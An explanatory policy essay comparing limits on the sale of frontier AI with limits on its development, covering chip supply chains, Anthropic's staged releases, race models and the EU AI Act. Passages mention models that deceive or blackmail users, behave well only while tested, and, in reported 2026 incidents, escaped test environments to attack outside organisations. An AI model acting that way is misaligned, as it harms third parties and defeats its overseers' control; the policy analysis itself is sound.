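# Limiting the sale of risky AI or limiting its development: which is more feasible under competition

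## Where AI can be limited: training, internal use, release and sale

Governments and companies can limit a risky AI system at two main points: when someone sells or releases it, and earlier, when its developer trains and improves it. A supply restriction is a rule or decision that limits who may buy or access an AI product, such as a government ban on a company offering its model abroad. A development limit is a rule or commitment that stops, slows or sets conditions on training and improving AI models, such as a requirement that a company get a licence before it starts a large training run.

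Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten US firms that build such systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These firms compete with each other, as do the countries they work in, so limiting one developer may let another take the lead. This problem affects limits on both development and sale, though not necessarily to the same degree.

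### From chips to customers

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example to follow because its US developer, Anthropic, gave dates and reasons for several of the steps. Anthropic described the model in a safety document in April 2026.

Pre-training, the first phase of training a frontier model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review. Very few companies design and make these chips. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. A government can therefore target its rules at a handful of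 firms. It can require export licences for chips, reports on large computing clusters, or identity checks on the customers of cloud providers, which already measure each customer's use to bill for it.

Outsiders can see a good deal at this stage too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, uses satellite images and permits to follow sites that go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such images as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements. But a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Rules on chips are similarly imprecise, because a shortage holds back medical research as well as weapons work.

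Training data is harder to monitor. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Website owners can recognise the company's crawler, but only the company knows the full mix of data. A rule could require developers to document their sources or to filter out material that teaches dangerous skills.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training refines it, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. During training, only the developer can examine what the model can do. A cloud host can count the calculations but see little else. This is why rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are popular. They set a threshold in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the developer must notify the government or obtain a licence. But the *International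 AI Safety Report 2026* describes how capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time when people use them. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training, so a growing share of progress is harder for outsiders to detect.

Testing overlaps with training. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so that testers could see the model's full capabilities. Early signs of strong capabilities worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting employees use a model widely, in case it damaged internal systems. Employees got an early version on February 24, 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version for a limited time in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it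 can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's check therefore came before release but after employees had started using the model.

Outside testers also work on the developer's terms. Anthropic released a later model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, although comparable US organisations had access. The *Financial Times* broke the story, and *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarises it. The institute did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's safety document. METR (2026) worked on the same version under an unpaid agreement. It had remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off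 on the final text. METR's observations date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release on November 9. A rule could instead require tests by a body that the developer does not choose, and could require them before the developer uses the model internally.

Once internal use begins, outsiders depend heavily on what the company publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August with redactions, covers unreleased models, the review before internal use, and the monitoring of that use. A government could require such reports, or require developers to get its approval before using a new model internally, where it can do harm before anyone outside knows about it.

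The next stage is release, which means making the model available to people outside the company. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic imposed this supply restriction on itself, though its own safety policy did not require it.

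On June 9, 2026, Anthropic put a successor, Claude Fable 5, on sale to all customers and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model, to a small group. It has continued this practice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone with strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Restrictions on supply can therefore set different conditions for different buyers of the same trained model, whereas a limit on training applies to good and bad uses together.

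Sale is also the stage that outsiders see best, since regulators, journalists and rivals can all try the product. A rule could require safeguards, identity checks on buyers or a licence for each market, and a government could order the seller to cut off access. Once the trained parameters of an open-weight model are published, the seller can no longer cut off access, because anyone can run and alter the model independently. Development also continues after sale, as companies study how customers use a model and keep fine-tuning it, so limits on development and limits on sale may alternately apply to the same system for as long as it is in service.

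### Rules between the two levers

Several common kinds of regulation fit neither definition neatly. One is rules on use, which tell people what they may do with AI. Gyges, in *Some Rough Notes on AI Policy*, wants the law to start with sale and use, and cites with approval the European Union's bans on social scoring by governments and on emotion detection in workplaces and schools. Such a ban leaves a developer free to train any model and to sell it for other purposes. Rules on use can still affect development indirectly, because customers who face heavy paperwork buy less.

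A compulsory test before release is a conditional restriction on supply, since the company may sell the model once it passes. The same test becomes a limit on development if the government requires a model to pass before the developer may use it to build the next one.

Some duties could apply to a whole company without specifying which of its models or products is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a statute for any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They take no position on what such a developer would have to do, but they describe a range of options. The lightest is to publish facts about its riskiest activities, including safety testing and internal use. A stricter statute might require it to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest option is the regime used for nuclear power plants, with operating licences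 for each site and continuous inspection. Publication duties alone don't prevent a company from developing or selling AI, but an operating licence that inspectors can withdraw would in effect limit development.

### Where regulation should start

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, is a prominent advocate of starting with use. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes the firm's case. Perault argues that governments left the basic protocols of the internet alone and held websites and users to account for what they did with them. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made." Fraud is already a crime whether or not it involves AI, so in his view extra paperwork for engineers protects no victim, and the money would be better spent training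 prosecutors. He also argues that startups can't put dozens of lawyers on compliance as large companies can, so rules on development would reduce competition and leave consumers with less choice. a16z has a direct interest in this argument because its funds own stakes in the kind of startups that would avoid the burden.

The history is selective, since governments regulate nuclear plants without waiting for an accident. The hammer comparison also depends on a person intending the harm and the tool carrying it out. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to risks where no person intends the harm, such as a model that deceives or blackmails its own user. That tendency would have formed during training, and the user could hardly detect it, let alone correct it. Leicht adds in *AI Is Not A Product* that product rules do not cover models a company runs internally, and that a developer desperate to keep up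 in a race may break the rules and accept the penalty.

New rules on use can also be more burdensome than they sound. Under HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. This is an argument against broad new statutes on use, but not against enforcing existing laws, which is Perault's first preference.

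Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, would start with the large developer. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) Much of their argument is against rules that depend on a model's properties. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. It is also unclear what should count towards the total, such as a failed training run or the compute used to generate synthetic data. A rule that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would avoid the need to measure compute, but it would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

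They also argue that many risks come from the firm as a whole rather than from any particular model. A rival state may steal an algorithm, or an employee may sabotage the security systems. Two models that are fairly safe on their own may be dangerous together. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." A rule based on spending would cover all these risks and exempt small companies.

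They are somewhat confident that a developer couldn't evade the rule by splitting its budget among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Courts and regulators already know how to treat such subsidiaries as one company, and with so few frontier firms, the split would be easy to notice. But they concede that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier. This looks like the more serious gap under competition, because a rule that binds only the leading firms benefits the firms behind them.

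The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also a think tank, wants governments to step in before training begins. In CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků accepts that tests before release are useful but lists ways they can fail. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch, and researchers have stripped a model's safeguards by further training for as little as $200. A capable model may recognise a test and behave well for its duration. Anthropic has since listed this among the limitations of its own assessment, in its August report, under the heading "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe." A model that fails its tests and never goes on sale can still be stolen. Janků concludes that governments should define which systems are "too risky to be developed in the first place" and demand safety guarantees in advance.

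Janků's example of a model leaking, Meta's LLaMA, is weaker than it seems, because Meta was already giving the weights to approved researchers when they leaked. A larger difficulty is that a government that forbids dangerous systems before anyone builds them needs a way to recognise them in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may not be clear until training ends. Regulators are therefore likely to fall back on training compute, with the gaps that o1-mini exposed. Janků also looks to international cooperation to reduce the pressure on competitors, so his proposal relies on agreements between the rivals themselves.

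Much of this dispute depends on where people expect the worst harm to occur. Perault's position is hard to fault if the main concern is fraud and other crimes committed with purchased tools, but it does little to address theft from a laboratory or a model that acts against its makers. The camps overlap, however. Gyges regards most training as a matter of free speech and academic freedom, yet accepts disclosure and government supervision for training at the cutting edge. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for some rules on use.

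### Five tests of feasibility

A limit can be popular and easy to enforce because it leaves the danger alone, so ease and usefulness need separate questions. On enforcement, LawAI recommends asking whether anyone can observe compliance, who will enforce the rule and whether the penalty deters. It adds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which favours spending on detection over larger fines. Rivalry raises a further question, about those who never agreed to the limit. For any proposal, then, there are five things to ask:

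1. Can lawmakers or companies adopt it? California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but a year later signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
2. Can anyone see a breach? An inspector can establish whether a shipment of chips crossed a border far more easily than whether a company's internal practice matches its public promises.
3. Can anyone stop a breach? A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.
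4. Does the limit hold up against rivals who do not join? If the United States banned new data centres, Gyges expects that companies would build them in another country and go on selling roughly the same products.
5. Does it reach the risk? A ban on selling a model does nothing to stop a thief from copying it off the developer's servers.

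## Why competitors find it hard to slow down

A developer that slows down for safety loses sales and falls behind its rivals, who benefit from the lower risk without giving anything up. Two developers can therefore end up in a race that both would rather avoid. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each developer chooses whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. A's payoff is listed first, and higher is better.

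| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. If B slows, A gets 3 points by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Racing earns A one point more whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by slowing. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it, but a fine of more than one point for racing would make slowing the better choice for both.

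Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2 points, because the winner shares in any disaster it causes. Slowing becomes the best reply to slowing, since it is worth 3 points, but racing is still the best reply to racing. The obstacle is now trust. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance that B slows is 70 percent, slowing is worth 2.1 points to A on average and racing 1.7. At 30 percent, slowing is worth 0.9 and racing 1.3. No fine is needed if each side can see that the other is slowing.

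A development limit penalises racing directly. A supply restriction that keeps rushed models off the market lowers the prize for being the only one to race, and once that prize falls below 3, the first game becomes the second.

### How careful will the winner be?

Developers also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

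A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at total safety if μ/(en) is above 1.

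Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
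| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing enmity between them always lowers it. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a close second skimps to stay ahead. Adding teams reduces the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ, the weight of capability relative to risk-taking in deciding who wins, is high. In that case only weak teams gamble on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

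These results depend heavily on how the model treats safety. Each unit of precaution lowers a team's score by one unit, so when μ is close to zero, skimping on precautions is nearly the only way to win, and no team takes any. When μ is large, skill decides the race and the danger shrinks. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, that second place earns nothing of its own, and that the teams choose once and can't make agreements.

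The finding about ignorance concerns knowledge of capability. It is easy to misapply to an agreement to slow down, which requires knowledge of conduct, something the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder trust. The model also leaves out customers, but e measures how much better it is to come first than second, so a supply restriction that reduced the winner's earnings would work like a cut in e.

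In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how quickly competing laboratories move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

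Two incentives explain the difference between these outcomes. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. Each also hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. If a lottery awarded the prize, the laboratories would take 55 months, with a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, even though each still chose its own speed. This favours limits that reduce the prize. But Gan tuned the contest so that three laboratories would race at the assumed speed, which builds in part of the result. Removing the prize also accounts for 91 percent of the improvement if it happens first, but only 39 percent if the laboratories already count all the danger they cause.

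The number of rivals also has a large effect. Two laboratories take about 28 months, and four take about 15. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly or not at all. Anthropic has withdrawn an earlier promise to pause.

### How lost sales reach the research budget

In these models, a supply restriction affects developers by changing the prize. In practice, it also reduces the sales revenue that helps pay for the next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from Anthropic's share-sale filing that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, so the company made a small operating loss, mostly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Most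 of the revenue comes from tokens, the units of text that models process (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026), so that income stops when customers lose access.

The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A developer with such commitments needs sales to keep growing, and a long ban on its best product could leave it unable to pay for the data centres it has ordered. If the ban covered only one company, its customers could also move to a rival and fund the rival's research instead.

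However, a sales ban could at first speed up research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses Anthropic's accounts to show that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of the company's computing expenditure in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as "a single, fungible pool", so it could give researchers the chips that had been serving customers.

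Gan's race model assumes that a laboratory uses half of its computing power for research and 45 percent to serve customers. At that split, the laboratory would finish in 18 months. Moving all the customers' share to research would shorten this to 14.6 months, while losing enough revenue to halve its research computing throughout would lengthen it to 22.1 months. Both changes are modest because the model assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of computing power.

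Lost sales would also take time to affect research. Nolan puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion. With no sales, that would cover more than two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate, although expenses are rising and lenders might lend less to a company that couldn't sell. A sales restriction lasting a few weeks would therefore have little effect on the research budget.

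User data also links sales to development, because developers learn less from a model that few people use. Their own employees can provide some of this data, particularly in programming, but they are few and unlike most users. Having fewer users also hurts safety, because some failures appear only when very many people try a product.

Investors will fund development without current profits if they expect future ones. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, partly to expand its computing capacity. Such investors could tolerate a ban on sales that was temporary or limited to one country. They would also have a reason to keep funding a developer that could use the model itself,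 for instance to build a better one that it expected to sell. But a permanent ban on sales in every large market would remove the profits they are waiting for.

A government that wants AI for intelligence or defence doesn't need the model to go on sale, so it would still have a reason to fund development under a restriction on sales. Some state money is already in the industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* notes that overlapping groups of sovereign wealth funds and institutions back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. But sovereign wealth funds invest on behalf of states and usually want a return, so their stakes are weak evidence that governments would replace lost sales.

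Company law leaves some room for restraint. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its public-benefit purpose. Its directors can therefore give up some revenue for safety, but the company still has to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

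### Slowing adoption or slowing research

Economists have modelled both kinds of delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman study adoption, the rate at which people start using a technology. Joshua Gans summarises their result as showing that adoption should be gradual when society learns about the risks as time passes. Gans (2025) instead assumes that people learn about the harms by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. The case for slow release therefore depends on whether people can learn about the risks by waiting. Independent testers can learn a good deal about a model's ability to attack computer networks before it goes on sale, but its effects on jobs or friendships are hard to study until people use it.

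Developers often know more than regulators, which makes it harder to choose a rule. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) shows that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A tax that stops a worried developer may not stop an optimistic one, who may also be more dangerous. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) adds that laboratories have little incentive to report their private beliefs truthfully when they want to go further than the regulator does. The rule it proposes resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a technology within limits. The company can still respond to what it learns, and if it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too.

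Gan compares the two delays directly by asking where a regulator should find more computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but keeps new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which also gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. In Gan's model, the regulator caps both how much service customers lose and how long new models are delayed.

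In the main scenario, taking the computing power from customers, mostly in the early months, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. But the more a laboratory already spends on research, the less delay a small cut causes, and above a research share of about 64 percent, the laboratory loses less by slowing research than by taking more from customers. Anthropic's figure of at least 73 percent is above that threshold, although it includes free users and internal use. OpenAI spent an estimated three quarters of its computing expenditure on research in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the better choice can change within a year.

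Both options assume that someone makes sure the idle chips are used for safety. An ordinary ban on sales or on large training runs doesn't require this, so the company decides what to do with them.

### Rival firms and rival states

A government can solve the first payoff game for companies under its own law. It can inspect every developer and fine those that race, so no company has to trust its competitors to hold back or risk losing customers to a less careful domestic rival. Nobody can enforce such a rule on a rival state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the general point that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a sovereign state's borders.

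A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell an unsafe model to its citizens, so a restriction on sales binds foreign firms that want customers there. But the country can't stop the company from training the model at home, or the foreign government from using it.

A foreign rival also limits how long a government can hold back its own companies without falling behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows the regulator a delay of at most 12 months. Adding the same cap to the race model raises the lowest chance of catastrophe that a common rule can achieve from 6 to 47 percent. Most of the benefit of slowing down in that model comes from delay beyond the first year, which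 would require an agreement with the rival.

Even the 12-month delay may not be enough to keep the risk low. In Gan's scenario, a regulator has 30 months in total, 18 at full speed plus the 12 of delay. To hold the danger to around 1 percent a month, it needs at least 17 months of safety research using every chip. Nobody has measured how productive safety research would be, and if it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the safety target and the deadline.

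### Does regulation hand victory to China?

American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China win. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the United States should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the government that state laws could harm national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to hostile countries. By 2026 he was arguing for pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities without halting training, to gain a year or two for safety work.

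*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) tests the argument for winning first and dealing with safety afterwards by that argument's own standards. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". It depends on three premises: moving faster for a while must produce a lasting lead, safety rules must slow developers enough to matter, and winning must add more security than a careless race destroys.

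On the first premise, Abiri notes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed sharply in 2024, despite far greater American investment. Training gets cheaper, companies publish their models, hackers steal secrets and researchers change jobs. This is good evidence against a lead of many years, but a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI speeds up AI research and the leader pulls away. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear and chemical weapons gave lasting advantages to the countries that kept them. But those weapons didn't help design their successors, so the comparison doesn't address the main worry.

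*Regulate or Compete?*, an early newsletter post from Navigating AI Risks, argued for regulation on the grounds that the United States was far enough ahead to adopt safety rules even if they slowed innovation. Abiri now argues instead that the lead is too short-lived to be worth sacrificing safety for. Each position is reasonable, but someone who switched between them to suit the latest figures would favour regulation whatever the figures were.

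Abiri gives more evidence on the second premise. A British sandbox for financial firms cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. China also regulates AI, and the technology company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot there for about six months during a security assessment. Abiri accepts that bad rules are costly, and cites a US banking law that added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses.

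These examples show that a well-run approval process is faster than a badly run one, but they don't show that it is faster than having no process. They also concern permission to sell, not limits on development. A safety test before release may delay a company by only weeks, whereas a limit on training has to slow development to succeed. The Chinese evidence is also about release, because the rules that delayed Baidu cover services for the public. The Chinese government also dropped a plan to license all such services in advance, which suggests that it was unwilling to slow its companies very much.

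The third premise is about security. Abiri argues that if a country races without safeguards, rivals will soon steal or copy what it builds, and it may lose control of its most capable systems. Defenders of the race reply that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models to make them safe. Abiri answers that today's models still deceive people and exploit loopholes even though researchers have full access to them. But this shows only that access isn't enough, not that researchers can do without it. The point about theft is stronger, because a rival that steals a model benefits from the leader's speed with little work of its own.

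If Abiri is right about theft and loss of control, racing while the other country slows down is worth 2 points, not 4, and two countries that trusted each other would both slow down. But that doesn't justify slowing down while the other country races, which still scores 0, while racing scores 1. For security rules and short tests, Abiri can reasonably claim that those numbers are wrong, because a country that protects its models loses little time and gives its rival less to steal. A limit that delayed development by a year would be much harder to defend without good evidence that China was slowing down too.

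## Rules that start at the market: the European Union and China

The main AI rules in both the European Union and China apply when a company offers a product to the public. Both governments also ask at that point how the company trained its models, so their rules about sale extend partly to development.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act applies the law to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not the provider is based in Europe. *Article 3* defines placing on the market as "the first making available" of a system or model in the EU, and making available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, with or without payment. A US company that opens a free chatbot to Europeans therefore has to comply. If it trains a more dangerous model and offers it only to Americans, it has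 no duties as the provider of that model, though lawyers disagree about models that a company uses internally.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, which helps universities more than companies that hope to sell their models. More importantly for frontier developers, it also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Lawmakers explain in a recital, or explanatory note, that they wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The duty to comply still applies once the results of that research reach the market.

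The Act still covers tests in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, such as when a hospital tries out a diagnostic tool on its patients.

Lawmakers drew the same line between building and selling when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban started on December 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But under the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. A provider breaks the ban only by supplying a system that it intends for such use, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate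 safeguards.

### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* (European Commission edition), the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model's actual capabilities don't present a systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

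The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This partly closes the gap that o1-mini exposed in rules based on training compute, but officials have to notice such a model before they can designate it.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from theft and intrusion.

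These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have the same legal duties, but they have to find another way to persuade the Commission that they meet them.

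The Code adds procedures and deadlines. Signatories must consider at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

### How far the duties reach into training

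Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Europe. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the notification may be due before training starts. The Commission says the duty applies when providers "know they are developing one of the most advanced models".

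If the company has signed the Code, it also runs light evaluations during training, at points chosen beforehand, such as each time the training compute passes a certain amount, and it has to secure the model's parameters during training. Before the model goes on sale, the company evaluates it fully, normally with help from outside testers, and writes a report for the AI Office. It doesn't have to wait for the office to approve the report.

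The company also publishes a summary of its training data, but only at release, when it is too late to change what the model was trained on.

Signatories of the Code agree to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, a promise that would limit development if companies applied it strictly. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges its own model against them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties rest on such self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

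So the Act gives regulators early notice of a large training run and some influence over how the company conducts it. It doesn't require the company to get permission before starting, and it doesn't limit the size of the run.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on new general-purpose models started on August 2, 2025. Models already on the European market by that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand information, access to a model for its own evaluations, and measures to reduce risk. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global annual turnover. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's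 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The office prefers to begin with technical discussions and to use these powers if discussion fails. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, which covered protection against security threats, independent testing and monitoring after release. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers in Europe, had found the office very cooperative until August, when it began to expect companies to have their documents ready.

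A harder case arose over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

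Bloomberg then reported that formal proceedings might open in December or January. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In four months of enforcement, the Commission has therefore asked many questions but announced no penalty against a frontier developer.

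Reporting has also failed at least once. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission could not fine anyone at that point.

The fines may not deter a frontier developer much. The Commission calculates the maximum from the previous year's turnover, so for a decision in 2026 it would use OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Three percent of that is roughly $390 million, or about four days of the company's costs that year. Losing access to the European market would cost far more. But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a restriction by shutting down one model and using another. He thinks regulators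 should consider measures aimed at preventing the next incident, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

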